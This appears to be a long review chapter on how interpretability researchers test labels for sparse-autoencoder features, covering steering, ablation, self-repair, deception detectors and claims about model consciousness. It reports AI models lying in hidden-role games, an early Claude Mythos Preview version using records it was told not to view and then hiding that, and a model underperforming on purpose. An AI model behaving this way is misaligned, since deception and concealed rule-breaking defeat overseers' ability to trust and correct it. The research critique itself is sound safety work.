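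A model with two internal numbers is enough to see why. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal on natural text and the model's output is $x_2$. Someone who plots the output against $x_1$ will find a perfect straight line with a slope of 1, and will expect that adding 1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 1. The true effect is 0. Collecting more text does not help, because the same observations fit every model of the form

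$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On natural text, $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, so all these models give the same output. But adding 1 to $x_1$ alone changes the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative.

The proof covers any intervention whose average change to the activations is not a combination of the differences between activations in the data. Guo and colleagues' test groups had at most eleven prompts each, so the proof covers nearly every intervention they tried. A larger and more varied collection of text would reduce the problem, but a correlation could still mislead if two features usually fire together or if the output does not respond linearly. A label's accuracy score is also based only on observation, so it can't determine the feature's effect either.

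Researchers who have the model's weights can do better, because they can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each activation changes. If $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is the change an intervention makes to the activations and $F$ is the output, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

In the two-number example, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the change is $(1, 0)$, so their product correctly gives 0.

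Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When removing a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, a straight line fitted to the activations and outputs, was right in 17–35%. The probes could score below 50% because they used only the last token of the prompt, so they often predicted no change for features that had fired earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

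In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first in a standard observational test barely changed that probability. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, but it illustrates how much ranking features by observation can differ from ranking them by effect.

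Gradients reliably predict the effect of changing a feature only when the change is modest. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and the effect of a change that large has to be measured by experiment.

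### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue for testing a grid of conditions that also includes other strengths, several features at once, and random directions. They tested the whole grid on small open models.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3 1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and added the feature's direction at different strengths to the model's activations, which typically have a length of about 1,600.

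| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. But at +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice and wrote about pondering "the nature of thought". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes one range of the feature's activity, not the direction's general effect.

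The Qwen evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Turning it down to −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and put every answer in the first person plural ("we"), while the text stayed about as varied as before. A wider search through 50 Qwen features found no other clear case. This does not show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed.

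The second part of the grid covers features that have an effect only when suppressed together. The researchers suppressed the disclaimer feature and two others, one labelled for philosophy of mind and the other for wonder and the cosmos. Qwen could still write a recipe with any one of them at −500. When all three were at −500, it sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of ingredients. The table shows how often these placeholders appeared across six prompts.

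| Change to the activations | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|
| All three features suppressed | 7 of 72 |
| Five other sets of three features suppressed | 0 of 360 |
| Philosophy feature alone, at twice the strength | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 |

Each row changes the activations by a similar amount, so the size of the change cannot explain the difference. The matched random directions are included to measure how much damage any change of that size would do. Here they reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third but usually left the recipes recognizable.

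About 90% of answers had no placeholders even with all three features suppressed, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go too far in describing the features as jointly necessary for writing with real content. Suppressing some other sets of three did more damage of a different kind, leaving up to 54% of answers stuck in loops or otherwise broken, compared with 4% for the original set. Only the kind of failure seems particular to these three features. The experiment also subtracted a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the features were active, so it did more than remove their contribution.

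Beating random controls is not enough to confirm a label, either. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that helped to distinguish people and things the model knew about from ones it did not. Steering with this feature had no effect on when the model declined to answer. Removing 200 selected features had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model invent more rather than judge its own knowledge better. Among answers about things the model knew, the share that were wrong rose from 62% to 77%, and the share that were right fell from 8% to zero.

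### When the model compensates

Removing a feature can also have too little effect to show that the model uses it. The simplest reason is that another feature carries the same information, so the effect appears only after removing both.

Ablating one part of a model may also change what other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer then contributed more to the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes an earlier example, in which a model had to finish a sentence with the right name. When researchers removed the attention heads that supply the name, backup heads took over, and heads that normally suppress the name did so less.

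Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and when it is removed, other parts of the model add 3 more than before. The score falls by only 1, so someone who judges the head by this total effect will underestimate its usual contribution by three quarters.

Some of this self-repair happens without any backup component, because models rescale their activations to a standard length before predicting the next token. If an activation has two perpendicular parts, with lengths 3 and 4, its total length is 5. After rescaling to length 1, the second part contributes 0.8. If we remove the first part, the second contributes 1.0, even though nothing else in the model has changed. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), traced part of self-repair to this rescaling. They found self-repair in several models and on ordinary text, but it was incomplete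 and varied a great deal between attention heads.

These experiments removed attention heads and layers, not SAE features. But removing a feature gives later layers the same kind of altered activations, so we should expect some compensation there too. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should then hold the part that normally produces an answer responsible for it, or the part that takes over. A claim about where the intact model does something has to be about the part that normally does it, which an ablation's total effect may not identify.

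### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a model stores a fact also identifies the best place to change it. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. Given a sentence about the Space Needle, GPT-J predicts "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

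$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value near 1 means the restored activations carry nearly everything the model needs for the answer. Other researchers had used the average results of this method to choose which layers to edit.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a specified false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice, edit success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

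Part of the reason may be that edits almost always worked. They achieved at least 96% of the largest possible change, on average, at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held for other editing methods and measures of success. Another possible reason is that tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer, while editing finds weights that can be changed to produce a new one. A strong enough edit may override a fact stored elsewhere in the model.

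Causal tracing and model editing are both causal methods that seem to locate a fact, but Hase and colleagues found that they can point to different layers. The results were more closely related when the researchers made the editing task resemble tracing by adding noise to the subject of the sentence. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

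### What necessity and sufficiency reveal about location

Steering with a feature can produce a behaviour even if the model does not normally use that direction to produce it, and other directions may work too. The case for the toxic persona feature is stronger than most because fine-tuning raises the feature's activation in the same models that become misaligned. But nine other features could also make GPT-4o malicious.

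The success of negative steering also does not show that the toxic persona feature is necessary. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the feature's direction can push the model past the point where the feature is absent, into a state that no text would produce. A test of necessity has to set the feature's activation to zero, or to a typical value, and change nothing else.

Hoang and colleagues ran a test like this on sets of features. In one task, Gemma had to spot certain words in a list and give the label the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine features at the final token reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 94% on average. The first nine are therefore close to necessary for this task.

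But the researchers had chosen those nine because they fired on at least 90% of the prompts. A feature that marks the end of a question would also qualify, and the model might need it to produce any answer. Some of the nine also appeared in other tasks. A necessary feature may also just pass on information that the model computed elsewhere, as the fibres beneath Broca's area may have just carried signals for Leborgne's speech.

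An ablation that has no effect does not show that the feature has no role, because redundancy or self-repair could explain the result. Researchers can look for backups by removing features together and by checking whether later layers' contributions change.

A successful test also applies to only one layer. The same information can lie along one direction at layer 12 and another at layer 16, so researchers could find a different set of necessary features at each layer, and both findings would be correct.

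## Do features labelled "deception" mark deception?

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. It is harder to test for than coffee or first letters because whether a statement is deceptive depends on why the speaker made it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, the kind that most worries safety researchers, and defines it as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Under this definition, a lie that nobody believes still counts.

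A false statement is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally saying something incorrect, and deception as any action or statement, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. The table applies this distinction to things a language model might do.

| What the model does | Says something false | Tries to mislead |
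|---|---|---|
| Gets a date wrong | Yes | No |
| Writes a swindler's lines for a user who asked for a story | Yes | No |
| Summarizes a fraud trial | No | No |
| Brings up a true but irrelevant fact to hide a mistake | No | Yes |
| Denies the mistake | Yes | Yes |

### Other people's lies

The deception-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet mostly got their labels from text like that in the second and third rows. Templeton and colleagues list features for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time and "treacherous turns", meaning betrayals by someone who has gained the upper hand. The passages that most strongly activate the treacherous-turn feature include one about a prosecutor who can break a promise once the accused has confessed. Those for biding one's time include one about a man who waits nearly ten years for revenge. The SAEs' training text contained no conversations in the format Claude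 uses with users, so the passages show characters and commentators, and none shows Claude misleading a user.

Such a feature most likely responds to deception as a topic. It might also fire when Claude deceives someone, since a model could use the same representation to describe a betrayal and to plan one, but we can't tell from the passages whether it does.

Steering gives some evidence that these features are linked to Claude's conduct. Templeton and colleagues used the secrecy feature to make Claude plan a lie, and they also used steering to correct a false statement that Claude made without it. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in the conversation, and it claimed to have forgotten. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the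 word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

The steered answers show that Claude had the information it needed to answer truthfully. But Claude may have been playing along with an odd request, so this doesn't show that its original answer was deceptive. The feature the researchers noticed was labelled as being about dilemmas, so a search for the word "deception" would have missed it.

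### Do the features fire when a model lies?

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" fire when a model lies, using a game of hidden roles. The researchers gave each model an invented record of the earlier rounds, in which it was secretly the leader of one side, and had the other players ask which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then looked at features in a Gemma 2 model with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these did not fire during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

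Even the secrecy feature may have fired because the game's prompt is about secret roles, rather than because the model lied. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report whether it fires just as reliably when the model tells the truth.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying about its side. Adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. This fits the idea that the labels describe a topic, though other features may have compensated. They describe their findings as preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models.

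Golechha and Garriga-Alonso got more encouraging results from a text version of the game Among Us, in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being caught. They took ten features that best separated answers from a model told to be honest and one told to be dishonest, then tested whether those features separated impostors from crewmates. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other:

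$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_D > s_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_D = s_H)$$

Here $s_D$ and $s_H$ are the scores of a deceptive case and an honest case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows results for five of the ten features.

| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
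| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The best detector had a label about honesty. Four other features with labels about honesty or giving information scored exactly 0.5, as a feature that never fires would. The last feature in the table was usually more active for crewmates, so it is informative but in the wrong direction. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond to analysis of deception, and crewmates spend their meetings working out who is lying.

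These scores measure how well a feature identifies the impostor's role, which is not quite the same as deception because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. A feature could score well by responding to the role alone. Steering with the best features did not make impostors more honest. Weak steering left them playing as before, and strong steering made them hallucinate.

### Evidence from audits

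The best evidence for these features comes from Anthropic's audits of its own models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 report on the model's testing, describes an early version that searched the web and received invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude answered from what it already knew and never mentioned the results. Features for attempts to override a model's instructions fired on the results, and one labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. A "fake explanations" feature fired during the answer.

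The investigators also checked this interpretation by having the model continue the transcript as an outside analyst would. In 12 of 30 analyses, it raised the concern that the answer was uncooperative or deceptive. Both methods support the claim that Claude represented the omission as concealment. But Anthropic had trained Claude to ignore planted instructions, so it may have been trying to resist manipulation rather than to give the user a false belief.

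In a false positive from the same system card, a "fraud/deception" feature fired when a user asked Claude to play a customer so that the user could practise for a call-centre job, although nobody was misled. The texts that activated the feature most strongly often involved someone assuming a false identity, and the feature made the words "fake", "false" and "disguise" more likely. "Pretending to be someone else" might therefore be a better label, as it covers both the fraud and the role-play. Anthropic could not rule out the alternative that Claude represented the role-play as deceptive.

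A case in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to separating accident from intention. An early version of the model had instructions not to look at certain records, which contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer by accident, used it, and hid that it had done so. Anthropic found no concerning features active during the accidental step. Features for cheating fired once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired during the cover-up.

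We would expect this timing if the features tracked dishonesty. But the model was also writing about how to avoid looking suspicious, so the features may have responded to those words. The investigators picked the transcript because they knew something had gone wrong, so we can't learn from it how often the same features fire in innocent conversations.

### Features and trained probes

The main alternative to a labelled feature is a probe, a classifier trained on activations from honest and deceptive examples. In the Among Us experiments, linear probes trained on data from outside the game reached AUROCs of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The best feature did about as well, but the probes used activations from a different model, Phi-4, so the comparison is only rough.

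In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a stricter comparison within one model, Gemma 2 27B. They trained the same kinds of probe on the model's raw activations and on the activations of 131,072 SAE features, using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The first two columns of figures are AUROCs for the simplest probe. The last column shows what a probe could achieve when it was trained on data from the same test and read the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

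| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to dangerous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Breaking the activations into features neither added nor removed much information about lying. With either activations or features, a probe trained on some lies was nearly useless on most of the others, although the last column shows that the activations did contain usable information. If the model had a single "deception" direction shared by every lie, a probe that found it should have worked on all four.

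The lowest scores are well below 0.5. In a Mistral model, the same probe scored about 0.13 on denials of dangerous knowledge, so it rated the honest answer as more deceptive in about 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. More simply, the probe may have learned some other difference between its training examples, such as a cautious tone, which was more common in these lies.

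Features have a practical advantage when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues built directions from the same few examples they had used to find features, by subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. They could not interpret these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the corresponding feature had worked. With plenty of data, probes can be very accurate. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations and tested them on AI agents with a hidden task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But an AUROC does not depend on how common deception is, so if deception is rare, most alarms could still be false.

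### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers often obtain deceptive examples by telling a model to deceive. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few SAE features that separate truthful from deceptive instructions almost completely. One at layer 16 was active almost only when the model was told to be truthful, and one at layer 32 showed the reverse pattern. Such features might represent the instruction rather than deception, since a model that answers falsely at a user's request isn't trying to fool that user.

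Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about the fact. Instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to leave something out. Spontaneous prompts only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another language model sorted the answers. For each kind of deception, Luikham calculated a named direction, which is not an SAE feature, by subtracting average activations:

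$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{honest}}$$

At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions, measured on the words of the answers, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. The directions clearly have something in common, but only 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other for fabrication, and only 19% for omission (the square of the cosine in each case).

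Probes also transferred between the settings, though better in one direction than the other. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on honest answers and its accuracy on deceptive ones.

| Training examples | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous | 98% | 93% |

Telling the types of deception apart was harder. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of honest answers in the spontaneous setting, but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

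Directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering. Luikham took the spontaneous prompts on which Llama had fabricated an answer and subtracted a fabrication direction. Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of the answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest, compared with an average of 35% for six random directions of the same strength. The percentages fit 28 and 25 answers out of 29, so the sample is small, but the gap from the random directions is large.

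These steering results don't locate deception in one direction. At the last token of the prompt, the directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of only 0.052 at layer 35. If they were as different in layers 19 to 32, where Luikham steered, then two nearly perpendicular directions could each suppress fabrication. Steering worked best at the last prompt token, but a probe trained there on spontaneous examples was right only 53% of the time.

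Luikham found that the judging model sometimes labelled answers as omissions because they left out details the user did not need, so the omission direction may partly reflect brevity.

### Removing "deception" from a small model

If deception were located in a few features, removing them should remove the ability. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried this on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and defined deception as giving a false answer when a prompt asks for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones. Kapelko trained SAEs on two of the model's layers and gave each feature a score:

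$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{highest activation on false statements}}{\text{average activation on true statements} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Each cycle removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features and then trained the model for five rounds on false statements alone. The overall deception score fell after each removal and recovered during the training. After ten cycles it showed no lasting decline, while the model's perplexity on ordinary text had risen from about 41.5 to 56.5. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so higher is worse.) Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the model and entangled with its general ability.

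The experiment supports a much weaker conclusion. The score favours rare features over ones that track falsehood. A feature that fires at strength 5 on one statement in every 1,000, whether true or false, scores $5/0.005 = 1{,}000$. A feature that fires at strength 1 on every false statement and 0.1 on every true one scores only 10. Removing the highest-scoring features also automatically lowers the overall score, whatever the model can still do.

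The recovery is also unsurprising, because Kapelko trained the model to produce false statements, and a model can relearn an ability even if it had been in one place. The rise in perplexity does not show that the removed features were important for language in general, since it happened mainly during the training, and repeated training on a narrow set of sentences can do the same damage. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control. Repeating the training without removing any features would also have been useful.

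More fundamentally, the task does not require the model to represent a listener, let alone to aim at giving one a false belief. DistilGPT-2 probably cannot distinguish the false statements from the true ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about where a model capable of strategic deception would represent deception.

### How do we know that a model meant to deceive?

Testing any deception detector requires examples that we know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, because labelling an example requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

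Behaviour can mislead people without being intended to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then go out to play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching how it reacts to a sceptical owner would help to tell which. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

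Role-play also makes it unclear whether a false answer is deception or fiction. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but surrounded its answer with stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, as though writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

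A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. With the prompts from the honesty test, however, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a deception detector would be correct not to flag it.

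Some cases are clearly deception because the model's written reasoning includes an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on these cases might be detecting the written intention rather than the deception. The Mythos Preview audit has the same problem.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence about belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer once an incentive to lie is removed, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. In one test, two models trained to have different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. A trained probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials,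 although the visible transcripts had the same structure. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the text does not, but the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled examples, unlike a feature with an automatic label.

Lying is only one form of deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that the agents deceived mainly by equivocating and less often by lying outright. A falsehood detector would therefore find nothing in much of what they said. Smith and colleagues suggest asking direct follow-up questions and applying the detector to the answers. An agent that had misled others without lying would then have to admit it, lie or equivocate again.

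## What do named features show about consciousness and emotion?

A label about consciousness is harder to test than one about deception. Researchers can sometimes establish that a model had information showing its answer was false, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a model feels anything. They therefore can't sort answers into conscious and unconscious ones to measure a feature's precision and recall. They can still study models' descriptions of themselves and which features change those descriptions.

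### Features that fire when Claude describes itself

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?" and looked for the features that fired most strongly. They left out any that also fired when they asked about the weather. The twelve they list include features for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for saying "I'm fine" without meaning it.

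These labels can be explained without a trapped mind hiding its distress. People often answer "How are you doing?" with "I'm fine", so a model trained on human conversation would likely learn to represent that reply whether or not anything is wrong. The same list also includes a feature for statements that machines lack consciousness and emotions, and one for employees doing their jobs. Templeton and colleagues noted that Claude might use a feature related to emotions to tell a user that it has none. They concluded that Claude's representation of its assistant character draws on familiar ideas about AI, and warned that an active feature for consciousness doesn't imply that Claude is conscious.

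The comparison with the weather also can't separate Claude's representation of itself from its representation of AI in general. Asking Claude what it is like to be some other chatbot would be a closer comparison.

Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants to minus two times its maximum and asked Claude who it was. Claude replied, "I am a person who is here to help you." The feature evidently helps control how Claude describes itself, but the reply is not evidence that Claude is really a person and had been hiding it.

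### Suppressing "deception"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) considered a similar conclusion about consciousness in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They prompted seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Five of the models reported an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did so in 96% and 66%. Six of the models almost never reported one under three comparison prompts: a request for a history of the Roman Empire, a request for ideas about consciousness, and the direct question alone. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial when asked directly.

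The instruction to avoid third-person explanations makes the usual denial awkward, since "I am a language model and have no experiences" is close to a third-person explanation. To find out whether the reports were role-play, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, for which the interpretability company Goodfire offered SAE features with automatic labels. They gave Llama the self-referential prompt, steered with one feature at a time, and asked it to answer honestly, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

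The table gives the number of yes answers in ten runs, from data that Berg and colleagues published online. The middle column is the same for every feature because a strength of 0 means no steering.

| Feature label | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 10 | 3 | 1 |
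| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 10 | 3 | 0 |

In each trial of the main experiment, they steered with two to four such features at once, picked at random. Llama's output included a claim to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% of 50 when they amplified them, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

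### The step that depends on the labels

Many readers expected the opposite result, because a model that is more willing to pretend should be more willing to pretend to be conscious. The argument that Llama's denials are the pretence goes like this:

1. Llama says it is conscious when experimenters suppress these features and denies it when they amplify them.
2. The features represent deception and role-play.
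3. So Llama deceives and role-plays less when experimenters suppress them.
4. A model that deceives less gives answers closer to what it represents as true.
5. So Llama represents itself as conscious, and its denials are role-play.

Berg and colleagues write that, taken at face value, the result implies that models "may be roleplaying their denials", but they don't claim that any current model is conscious. Others have described the result less cautiously. The essay *claude and performative uncertainty* reports it as "When Llama was at its least deceptive, it claimed to have subjective experiences", although it later allows that the labels may be inaccurate.

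Step 2 comes from the labels. Step 3 needs more than accurate labels, because a feature that responds to deception as a topic might not control whether Llama deceives anyone. Some evidence suggests that such features don't. When DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in the same model, it kept lying about its role in their game.

The unexpected direction of the result could be a sign that step 3 is wrong. Berg and colleagues reason that if the claims of consciousness were role-play, amplifying role-play features would have produced more such claims. This prediction assumes that the claims are role-play and that amplifying the features makes Llama role-play more. Since the prediction failed, at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

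The last feature in the table gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. A model that was concealing its artificial nature should present itself as human. With this feature at +0.6, Llama never claimed to be conscious, and typical answers under amplification included "I am executing code". Llama may have been playing the role of a machine, but the label would then be wrong about which role it was playing.

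### Does suppression make Llama more truthful?

Berg and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the features affect honesty. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of answers as truthful when the features were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. The truthful share was higher under suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

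This is good evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the judge could choose only between "truthful" and "deceptive", so honest mistakes counted as deception. Berg and colleagues also report scores only for the two steered conditions. If Llama scored around 44% without steering, suppression would not have improved its score, and amplification would only have made its answers worse, as strong steering often does.

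### Missing controls

Without steering, Llama answered yes to the yes-or-no question in three of ten runs. This baseline is enough to show that suppression changed Llama's answers, but with only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The main experiment, which steered several features at once, has no unsteered condition of its own.

A more important omission is that Berg and colleagues don't report steering with random or unrelated features. Most directions would produce opposite effects to some extent when added and subtracted, because the effect of a small change is roughly proportional to the steering strength and so reverses when the strength changes sign. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for the label. It is more impressive that all six features had effects that went the same way, which would happen only one time in 32 if each were equally likely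 to go either way. But features with related labels may well have similar directions, in which case they are not six independent tests.

A comparison with random features would show how large an effect is ordinary. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable procedure, which repeats the whole experiment with random groups of features, each the same size as the group of interest. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* suggests that this comparison would matter here. Researchers used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B to try to restore the performance of a model that was deliberately underperforming. Features related to deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested did only slightly better than unrelated ones, and the results were mixed.

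In one of two other controls, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after the three comparison prompts, with 20 trials of each, and got no reports of experience under either suppression or amplification. They take this to show that the effect is specific to self-reference. The result also counts against the idea that suppression just makes Llama say yes to everything.

But this control is a problem for the claim that denials are role-play. If the features sustained a false denial, suppressing them after the Roman history prompt should also have produced some admissions. Berg and colleagues could reply that Llama has experiences only while attending to itself, so its denials at other times are sincere. They would then have to give up one of their supporting arguments, that denials after the comparison prompts sound scripted.

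The other control tests whether suppression weakens the effects of safety training in general, which could include a habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues steered Llama on requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Under suppression, the average ratings were between 1.00 and 1.35, so suppression did not act as a general jailbreak. The largest difference was for toxic content, where the average rating was 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification.

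A model could learn to deny consciousness separately from learning to refuse violent requests, and suppressing the features might affect only the denials. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and that settling the matter would require models without the relevant training. They also acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case suppressing role-play features would not stop the imitation.

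### Persona, agreement and style

If the features don't control honesty, they might control which character Llama plays. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied a direction that separates the usual assistant character from others. Steering the same Llama model away from the assistant shifted its answers to questions about itself towards a mystical persona. When Berg and colleagues suppressed the features, Llama gave answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", which would suit that persona.

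It may also be hard to suppress role-play without affecting the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found, in a Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, that features for the assistant's own traits and identity stay active when the model plays another character, but not when it writes about a character in a story. Steering with some of these features changed the role-played characters but not those in stories. A feature that fires during role-play could therefore be partly a feature of the assistant. If so, suppressing it removes the character that denies being conscious, without revealing what Llama believes.

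The table slightly supports the persona reading. At −0.6, the three features with labels about pretending or role-play gave 29 affirmations in 30 runs, compared with 22 in 30 for the three about deception. But this division was made after seeing the data, and the numbers are small.

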